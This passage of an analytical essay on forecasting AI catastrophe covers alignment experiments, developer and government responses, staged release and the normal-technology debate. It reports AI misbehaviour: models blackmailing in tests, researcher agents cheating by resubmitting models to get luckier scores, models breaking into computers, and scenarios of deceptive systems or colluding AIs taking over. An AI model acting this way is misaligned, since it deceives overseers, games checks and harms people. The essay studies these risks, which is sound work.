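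Training a model on situations close to the test gave less reassuring results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. A forecaster who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the risk had almost disappeared.

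Lindsey was more pessimistic in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods can generalise well even if most don't, so this fits the experiments with ethical advice. But the Mythos 5 incident happened after Anthropic adopted its improved training, so the best methods still leave serious gaps.

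*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for more capable models. AI agents worked as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, including deception, power seeking and making claims that a source does not support. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

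The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which the study collected human ideas, the agents beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so they don't have to be better than people to speed up the work.

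Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on an index of general capability. The audit also covered only the failures that the researchers had chosen to work on.

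The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers caught these cases through monitoring, and none of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares would not find these experiments very reassuring. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers can learn only from systems too weak to overpower humanity, but need methods that work on the first system strong enough to do so. That system may be able to do things no earlier one could, such as successfully deceive its developers, and if the method failed then, nobody would be left to correct it.

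No experiment on today's systems can rule this out, because people can still switch those systems off. The objection is strongest if capability increases suddenly. If capability grows gradually, the first dangerous system may be only a little more capable than the last safe one, and a fix that still works on a somewhat stronger model might be enough. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on the size of that difference, which neither side can measure yet.

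A person can also be pleased with progress so far and still expect a high risk. Hubinger, whose extinction estimate caused the panic in September 2026, wrote a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most language models at the time were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones.

### Whether developers apply the fixes

Developers have good reasons to apply many safety fixes, since customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or breaks into other people's computers. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and it changed its security and training after the hacking incidents became public in the summer of 2026. However, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness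 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems that the company had already described in documents about earlier models.

A developer may also be reassured by a safety gain and move faster. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the developer releases one generation a year. Researchers then halve the risk to 0.5%, and the developer starts releasing two generations a year. The yearly risk is back to almost exactly 1%, even though each generation is safer than before.

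There is some evidence that developers are speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Competition alone could explain the acceleration, so this doesn't show that safety gains caused it. But a forecaster who counts safety improvements per model also has to account for how quickly new models arrive.

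Developers' promises to slow down are not a firm basis for a forecast. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and lists safety measures that have cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to one of its Mythos models. Anthropic seems willing to lose some money for safety, but outsiders cannot be sure how much it would give up if a rival were close behind.

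Automation could make fixes easy enough that developers no longer have to choose, but it also speeds up work on making AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers get clearer and quicker feedback. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some dangerous behaviour may show up only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study it.

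### Low risk because of limited abilities

Whether a risk stays low depends partly on why it is low today. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". Its previous report had rated the risk "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Two verbal ratings from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the risk was falling.

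Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though it did not remove anything.

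This is good news about the models of summer 2026, but it gives little support to forecasts that the risk will keep falling. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much damage, the risk will rise as they become more capable unless safeguards and training improve enough to replace that protection. The protection may already be weakening. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI systems that speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

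## Reactions of governments, rival developers and other AI systems

Others besides safety researchers respond to danger. Governments can restrict a technology, rival developers can speed up or hold back, and an AI system might report another one that misbehaves or join it. Many forecasts treat these responses as fixed. Accounting for how they might change is hard, partly because people also react to the forecasts.

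### Forecasts that change the outcome

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the behaviour of the people and institutions it is about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on how to reward forecasters, gives inflation and crime as examples. A prediction of high inflation changes what consumers do, which changes inflation, and a prediction of crime changes where the police go, which affects how much crime there is.

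Some forecasts help make themselves true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and gave the example of a bank run, in which depositors who fear that the bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Other forecasts are self-defeating, because the people who believe them act in ways that stop them coming true. Merton called these "suicidal" prophecies, and Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, notes that they have attracted little attention.

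A forecast of an AI catastrophe might persuade a government to stop a reckless project, or it might persuade people that nothing can be done. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, lists the second effect as a danger, along with panic and short-sighted grabs for resources.

A forecast could also start a race. Biggs describes reactive conflict, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is aggressive, and the other retaliates. If American officials believe China is rushing towards powerful AI, they may fund a crash programme. Chinese officials who see it may do the same, and each side would then think it had been right about the other.

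Even a forecast about dates can influence the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a plan for the whole industry because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 could attract money and staff that bring the date forward, even if the forecaster meant it as a warning.

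Forecasts are also hard to grade because they can change what people do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, governments respond, and no catastrophe happens. Critics may call the forecast a false alarm even if it helped prevent one. *Save 2050* warns that a forecaster loses trust when this happens repeatedly, and recommends conditional wording such as "if nobody acts, then...".

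That wording helps, but *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a forecaster can then steer a decision by giving dishonest answers about some of the options. For example, someone who wants governments to pause AI development could exaggerate the risk of continuing. If governments then paused, nobody would find out that the figure was too high.

### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

The best-known self-defeating forecast of a global danger may be President Kennedy's 1963 forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons. In March of that year, when four countries had them, a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in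 which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

Kennedy was arguing for the treaty by describing what might happen "unless we are successful". According to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, he believed that a test ban would stop other countries from getting the bomb. Later writers often treat his warning as a failed prediction. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?*, for example, says he predicted 10 to 20 new nuclear states by 1975.

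The warning assumed that without an agreement, many of the countries that could build nuclear weapons would do so. Other forecasters of the period made a similar assumption. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of nuclear forecasts and found that the early ones were too pessimistic, partly because they focused on which countries had the technology rather than which governments wanted a bomb.

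Governments responded. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, less than five months after Kennedy spoke. In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation concluded that a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, took effect in 1970. The superpowers also promised to protect some countries and threatened to punish others.

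By 1975 there were seven nuclear powers, compared with the 15 or 20 that Kennedy had feared. Only China, Israel and India had joined the original four. Sokolski (2021) counts four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea). Together with the five that the treaty recognises, that makes nine.

The treaties and guarantees probably helped, but the gap between 15 or 20 and seven does not measure how much. An article on the history site Bunk compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Some governments also had their own reasons not to build a bomb, so Kennedy's numbers might have been too high even without any treaties. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, whether a different belief would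 have led to a different outcome, applies here as well, but nobody can rerun the 1960s to find out.

Other nuclear forecasts made matters worse. A 1957 US intelligence estimate said the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. Yusuf found that exaggerated forecasts of Soviet strength encouraged arms control but also gave the American security establishment a reason to build a much larger arsenal than it needed for deterrence.

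One success doesn't show that a response always comes. The atomic bomb had already destroyed two cities, so officials had no doubt about what it could do, whereas officials today disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Warnings can also be late. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for it. For dangers that could kill everyone, the historical record can contain only successes and near misses, because nobody would be left to record a complete failure.

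### What a response does to an estimate

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% if nobody outside the developers reacts. A reaction prevents the catastrophe only if three things happen: a clear warning comes in time (60% likely), governments respond to it (50% likely if there is a warning) and the response works (50% likely if they respond). The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, so the chance of a catastrophe falls by 15%, from 30% to 25.5%.

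That reduction is small, even though each step is at least as likely as not and, in the model, a successful response removes the danger completely.

Now suppose the same forecast also alarms rival developers or countries into racing, which raises the danger to 36% before any response. The response then reduces it to 36% × 0.85 = 30.6%, so the forecast no longer has a net benefit. The same is true whenever racing raises the starting danger above about 35%.

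The table shows how the results change with other figures.

| Warning | Response | Response works | Danger without a race | Danger with a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 21.9% | 26.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 25% | 27.8% | 33.3% |

Even if a forecaster is confident that governments would act and puts 90% in the second column, the danger without a race is still above 20%. To halve the estimate, the forecaster needs high figures at every step, and the argument that governments won't just stand by is about only one of those steps.

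The steps may also be linked, which can lower the danger. Half the warnings might be unmistakable, such as an accident that kills thousands, and half ambiguous. The chance that governments respond and the chance that the response works might each be 80% after an unmistakable warning and 20% after an ambiguous one. Each step still averages 50%, but the chance that both succeed rises from 25% to 34%, and the danger without a race falls to 23.9%.

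A forecaster should make this adjustment only to an estimate that leaves reactions out. Some teams in the 2022 tournament had already allowed for regulation, so cutting their estimates by another 15% would count its effect twice.

### Rivals that can defend themselves

The simplest model of an AI catastrophe has one developer, whose AI system becomes extremely powerful while everyone else stays much the same. *AI 2027* is more detailed, with an American and a Chinese project, but Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that it makes a similar simplification. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. But in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin asked why a world with such medicine would have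 no better defence against germs.

He roughly estimated that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a further factor of three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, which one person passes to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

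Buterin thought that a good chance of an attack even partly failing could be enough to deter an AI system that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose, though he did not claim that humans would win easily. He said collective defences would work only if the hostile AI did not already control everyone's physical security, could not hack all the defences at once, and did not control information so completely that nobody wanted to defend themselves. He called his arguments speculative and said they were stronger if powerful AI took longer to arrive.

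Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, answered Vitalik Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he expected the leading companies to buy, merge with or crush their competitors before any attack, leaving no friendly rival to install the filters. He thought even a six-month lead might be too much for a defender to overcome. The hostile AI would also be doing most of the research on defences and could quietly neglect the ones that threatened its plans.

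The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed in the comments. He argued that building factories and weapons takes years, so a defender six months behind might do fine. He also suggested that developers could catch sabotage by asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences, asking the AI for its own list, and looking for good ideas it had left out. Kokotajlo replied that people would not agree on which missing ideas were suspicious, so the comparison would not lead to any action.

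People often fail to build defences that they could build. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI, there is no AI that talks people out of psychosis induced by chatbots.

Buterin is right that *AI 2027* leaves out some defences, and a forecaster who copies its ending will probably overestimate how easily an AI could kill everyone. But these defences only reduce the risk if somebody installs them in ordinary buildings before an attack, when the danger may still look remote. They also do less against an AI that takes power without using a plague.

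### Several AI systems at once

If several developers build powerful AI systems, the systems might restrain one another. Whether this lowers the risk depends on what it takes to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each of three AI systems independently has a 20% chance of being dangerous because its goals conflict with what people want. If a single dangerous system can do irreparable harm on its own, the risk is the chance that at least one of the three is dangerous, which is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That is more than double the risk from a single system. If any one safe system can stop the others, harm occurs only when all three are dangerous, and the risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is one twenty-fifth of the risk from a single system.

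The second case is much less reassuring if one flaw can affect all the systems, as one fire damaged many cables at Browns Ferry. If there is also a 10% chance that a training method used by all three developers makes every system dangerous, the chance that all three are dangerous rises from 0.8% to 10.7%. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thought such shared flaws likely, since even hundreds of AI companies would be using similar methods and data.

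Dangerous systems with different goals might still come into conflict with one another. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expected them instead to cooperate, overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that one of them could do better by reporting the others to humans. He argued that humans can make open offers backed by contracts and courts, while AI systems plotting to break the law have little reason to trust each other's promises. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after a revolution.

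Finnveden supported making such offers but doubted they would be enough. He didn't expect humans to offer a large share of the world's future resources, and he thought sufficiently capable AI systems could make accusations and technical proposals that no human could evaluate. Davidson accepted that AI systems would probably become better than humans at making deals.

People can more easily watch for collusion between AI systems while the systems are weak enough for people to understand their messages to each other. A forecaster who relies on AI systems to check one another therefore has to assume either that people will continue to understand these messages or that at least one very capable system is trustworthy.

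### Racing and war

Competition between developers also puts careful ones at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making an AI system safe to delay a company by more than three months. If its rivals were only three months behind, the company would lose its lead by doing that work, and a less careful developer would have the most advanced system.

Rivals could still avoid a race. Developers and governments that think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to stop together, and they may be wrong about how fast the other side is moving, as American intelligence was about Soviet missiles in 1957. Rivals have also agreed to check on each other despite deep mistrust. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites.

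War would make such an agreement far less likely. Barnett argues that a direct conflict between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy about AI, and that each side might push for more advanced systems in the hope of a decisive military advantage. But a war could also slow AI development, because a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and fighting could damage them or cut off their supplies. It is unclear which effect would be larger, but a slowdown caused by war would be a poor substitute for one with inspections, because each side would expect the other to cheat.

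### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions have less reason to act on what people want. Each step may look sensible, such as a company replacing a slow department with AI or a ministry using AI to draft its rules. But people could end up with little say over their future and no way to get it back.

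A forecaster who asks only whether an AI system will rebel gives this route a probability of zero. It can happen even if no system has hidden goals or fails a safety test, so better alignment of individual systems may not prevent it.

The main reply is that people would notice, and many would object long before they had lost everything, while they still had votes, property and legal rights. Barnett notes that job losses could turn the public against AI. But as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, restricting it also becomes more disruptive in the short term. People may dislike what is happening to them and still be unwilling to give up the systems that run their hospitals and pay their pensions. This process would probably be slower than a sudden takeover, so people would have more time to respond, but any single event would be less likely to alarm them into doing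 so.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments have not stood still while AI has advanced, but they have not all pushed in the direction of caution.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the most capable models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models, including by fining their developers. This makes a response more likely after a warning such as the hacking incidents of 2026, though fining a developer would not necessarily stop a dangerous model.

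In the United States, lawmakers have mostly fought over who may regulate AI. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though the vote did not itself restrain any developer. Buterin welcomed the vote but thought it was unclear what should come next after the failure of SB 1047.

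In a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to be able to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In that case a government was trying to remove a developer's limits. The limits concerned how people use AI, not whether it escapes their control, so the dispute has little direct bearing on extinction. But it shows that a government's military interests can conflict with a developer's caution. Buterin considers military and related organisations the main source of risk and expects them to demand exemptions from any treaty that slows AI down. A model in which government action can only lower the risk leaves out the possibility that governments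 raise it.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A government may want to stop a dangerous AI project but no longer be able to. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, examined how this could happen.

He started from a plan for an international agreement. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another to prevent cheating. Parts of this would be feasible today, because a few factories make almost all the advanced chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power.

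The plan gets harder to carry out as AI research advances. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,700 after three years at the slowest rate, or about 28 after two years at the fastest. Inspectors could find a data centre with 100,000 chips more easily than a small room with 28.

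Restraint also gets much harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. A model is a file that people can copy, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. If the developer or a thief publishes the model, governments may never regain control of it.

Barnett expects AI companies to become richer and to lobby against restrictions, perhaps using their own persuasive AI systems. He considers their influence and a government's refusal to accept inspections to be reversible obstacles. He rates society's dependence on AI and the wide spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and advances in training methods as almost impossible.

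In the response model, such changes would reduce the chance that a response works. If that chance fell from 50% to 25%, as in the last row of the table, the danger would be 27.8% without a race and 33.3% with one. Barnett gives no probabilities, so forecasters can't use his paper to estimate how large the fall should be. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to enforce an agreement against others. But he argues that nobody can currently identify the points of no return in advance, so governments that wait for an unmistakable warning may receive it too late.

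Barnett's advice partly conflicts with Buterin's. Barnett wants chips to stay concentrated in places governments can monitor. Buterin also supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but wants AI capabilities spread widely enough that no single system can overpower everyone else. Publishing a capable model could therefore lower the danger by strengthening defenders, or raise it by putting the model beyond any government's reach. A forecaster has to decide which effect is stronger before moving the estimate up or down, and the answer may change as models become more dangerous.

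## Deployment in stages

Governments and rivals have more time to react if a new AI system takes a while to spread beyond the laboratory. Some disaster scenarios leave out this delay, so that a very powerful system can reach power grids, banks and armies soon after its developer finishes it. In practice, developers test a model, sometimes give it to a few customers first, and then wait for everyone else to find uses for it. A forecast that leaves out these steps may overstate the risk, but only from dangers that arise after release.

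### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that capabilities grow in small steps, that developers release each model in stages, or that society adopts AI slowly. Any of these can happen without the others.

AI capability, release and adoption can move at different speeds. A laboratory's best model might go from writing short programs to running whole research projects in one year, while hospitals and courts still use ten-year-old software because they need years to test and approve anything new. Or the laboratory might improve its models only slightly each time but give every version to all its customers at once, so that a hundred million people use it that week. A developer can also release a model in stages after a sudden jump in capability, for example by giving it to 40 companies before anyone else.

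Sarma and colleagues similarly separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for the full automation of labour is 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Many respondents evidently expected adoption to take decades. Wording probably explains some of the gap, but different phrasings of the same question usually change the answers by only 10 to 15 years.

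The kind of gradual change that matters depends on the danger. A criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon needs access to the model, so a restricted release makes that help harder to get. People would gradually lose influence to AI only if institutions adopted it widely. But an AI system could escape from its developer before it had any customers.

### How small failures can prevent large ones

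Staged release lowers the risk if a small group of users runs into a problem before it can do much harm. Suppose a flaw makes a model act destructively once in every 1,000 tasks. A developer that tests the model on 500 tasks has a 39% chance of seeing the flaw. If 40 customers then run 10,000 tasks in total, at least one customer will almost certainly see it, and the developer can withdraw the model before 100 million people have it.

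If the flaw appears only once in a million tasks, those 10,000 tasks have a 1% chance of revealing it. After a full release, a hundred million users each running one task a day would trigger it about 100 times a day. Stages therefore catch common failures much better than rare ones.

Deployment in stages is good enough for most products. A rare flaw that deletes someone's files is a nuisance, and the developer can fix it after the first complaints. But if a flaw could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears, the developer may have no smaller failure to learn from beforehand.

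### After 98 safe releases

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of a failure from a record of past trials:

P(next release fails) = (failures so far + 1) ÷ (releases so far + 2)

After 98 releases without a serious failure, the next has a 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, chance of one. The rule assumes that every release has the same unknown chance of failure, p, and that before the first release all values of p from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. The chance of 98 safe releases is then (1 − p)⁹⁸, so values of p that fit the clean record well get more weight. The weighted average is:

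∫ p(1 − p)⁹⁸ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)⁹⁸ dp = (1/9,900) ÷ (1/99) = 1/100

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Even if all this holds, the record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same reasoning gives about a 50% chance of at least one serious failure in the following 98 releases. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Before any releases, the rule gives the first one a 50% chance of failing, which is very pessimistic for an ordinary chatbot. Someone who started out expecting about one failure in 100 releases could reasonably end up with an estimate near 0.5% for the next release.

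A bigger problem is that the next release may not resemble the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the new model is much like its predecessors, in which case the chance of serious failure is 1%, and a 20% chance that it can do something dangerous that none of them could, in which case the chance is 10%. The total chance of serious failure is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Of this, 2 percentage points come from the possible new ability, about which the earlier releases provide no evidence. Even 1,000 safe releases would therefore leave the total just over 2%.

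A system can also fail because people use it in a new setting. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

The record is least useful if a system behaves differently when the stakes are higher. A model might behave well as long as its developer can switch it off, and badly once the developer can't. Its 98 releases would look exactly like those of a safe model. A forecaster who started with a 5% estimate of having such a model should still estimate 5% after all 98.

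The record also leaves out models that developers decided not to release. It reflects both the models and the developers' screening, so it stops being a good guide if competition makes the screening less strict.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose criticism of existential risk forecasts came up earlier. By "normal" they mean like electricity, which took decades to change the world. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

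Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which happens more slowly. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals using the editor to make simple apps as early adoption. A sudden advance in methods doesn't immediately speed up the later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

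Their argument doesn't depend on models being weak. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood the argument.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, begins with the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complicated models fail in ways that are hard to predict and regulators demand proof that products work.

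The AI Futures Project objects that these are the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in one year. The group also thinks AI developers, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis because it needed separate treatment, so their argument doesn't cover armed forces.

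The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash thousands of times on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so AI systems might also learn from far less experience than they need now. A commenter on the reply noted that teenagers may have an advantage because evolution has given them much of the balance and coordination they need. This weakens the comparison but doesn't show that machines must always learn slowly.

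Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim about existential risk is that an AI system has to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run anything important.

The AI Futures Project's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. So people don't always insist on good behaviour before they use a system. But answering questions on a social network is very different from controlling a power station, and the example doesn't show that anyone would let Grok do that.

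Passing tests in minor roles is also less reassuring if the system is deceptive. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by inspecting a model's internals, using other AI systems to look for lies, and limiting the damage with restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, but doubts they would work on much more capable ones. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

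People disagree about how capable AI could become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can be meaningfully more intelligent than people who use AI tools, and they think trained humans are already near the limit of possible performance in areas such as forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since the best forecasters have kept improving as their methods improved.

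The remaining disagreements are about what to do under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have also differed by a factor of ten, and that many people dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative in early 2020. It also argues against waiting to prepare until more advanced AI is closer, citing problems such as government debt and antibiotic resistance that became harder to solve because earlier generations put them off.

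### What the adoption figures support

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures come from August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Many more people use it now, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. This growth fits the AI Futures Project's prediction, but some weekly users may use AI only for minor tasks, such as finding a recipe. User counts and surveys of doctors don't measure how often AI systems make important decisions without a person checking them.

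The figures rule out the argument that adoption will be slow because people are too worried about mistakes to use AI at all. Institutions could still take decades to reorganise around it. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, it is too early to tell, and electricity looked unimpressive for much longer than that.

The AI Futures Project has better evidence about the adopters it considers most important. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year before similar contracts appear in *AI 2027*. AI developers also use their own models before anyone else can. A forecaster could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of hospitals and factories and still expect the most dangerous uses to come early.

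### How developers released models in 2026

Anthropic was unusually cautious in releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company decided against a general release largely because attackers could use these skills too. It gave access to partners that maintain important software, roughly 40 of them according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction, so another developer, or Anthropic under more pressure, could have chosen differently.

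Restricting access gave defenders some time, but not much. The head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities estimated that competitors could match the model within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic also said in its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), that it expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety. *AI #165*, a weekly newsletter, reported that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to the model despite the restriction.

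Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model before making one as capable as Mythos Preview widely available. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic knowingly made the safeguards strict enough at first to block some harmless requests, and expected to reduce these mistakes through further testing after launch. Vetted users could get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

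Staged release worked here much as its supporters hope, though nine weeks is a short stage. It also deals mainly with misuse. Passing a dangerous question to a weaker model hinders a criminal, but it does little about a model that goes beyond its instructions while working on a harmless request.

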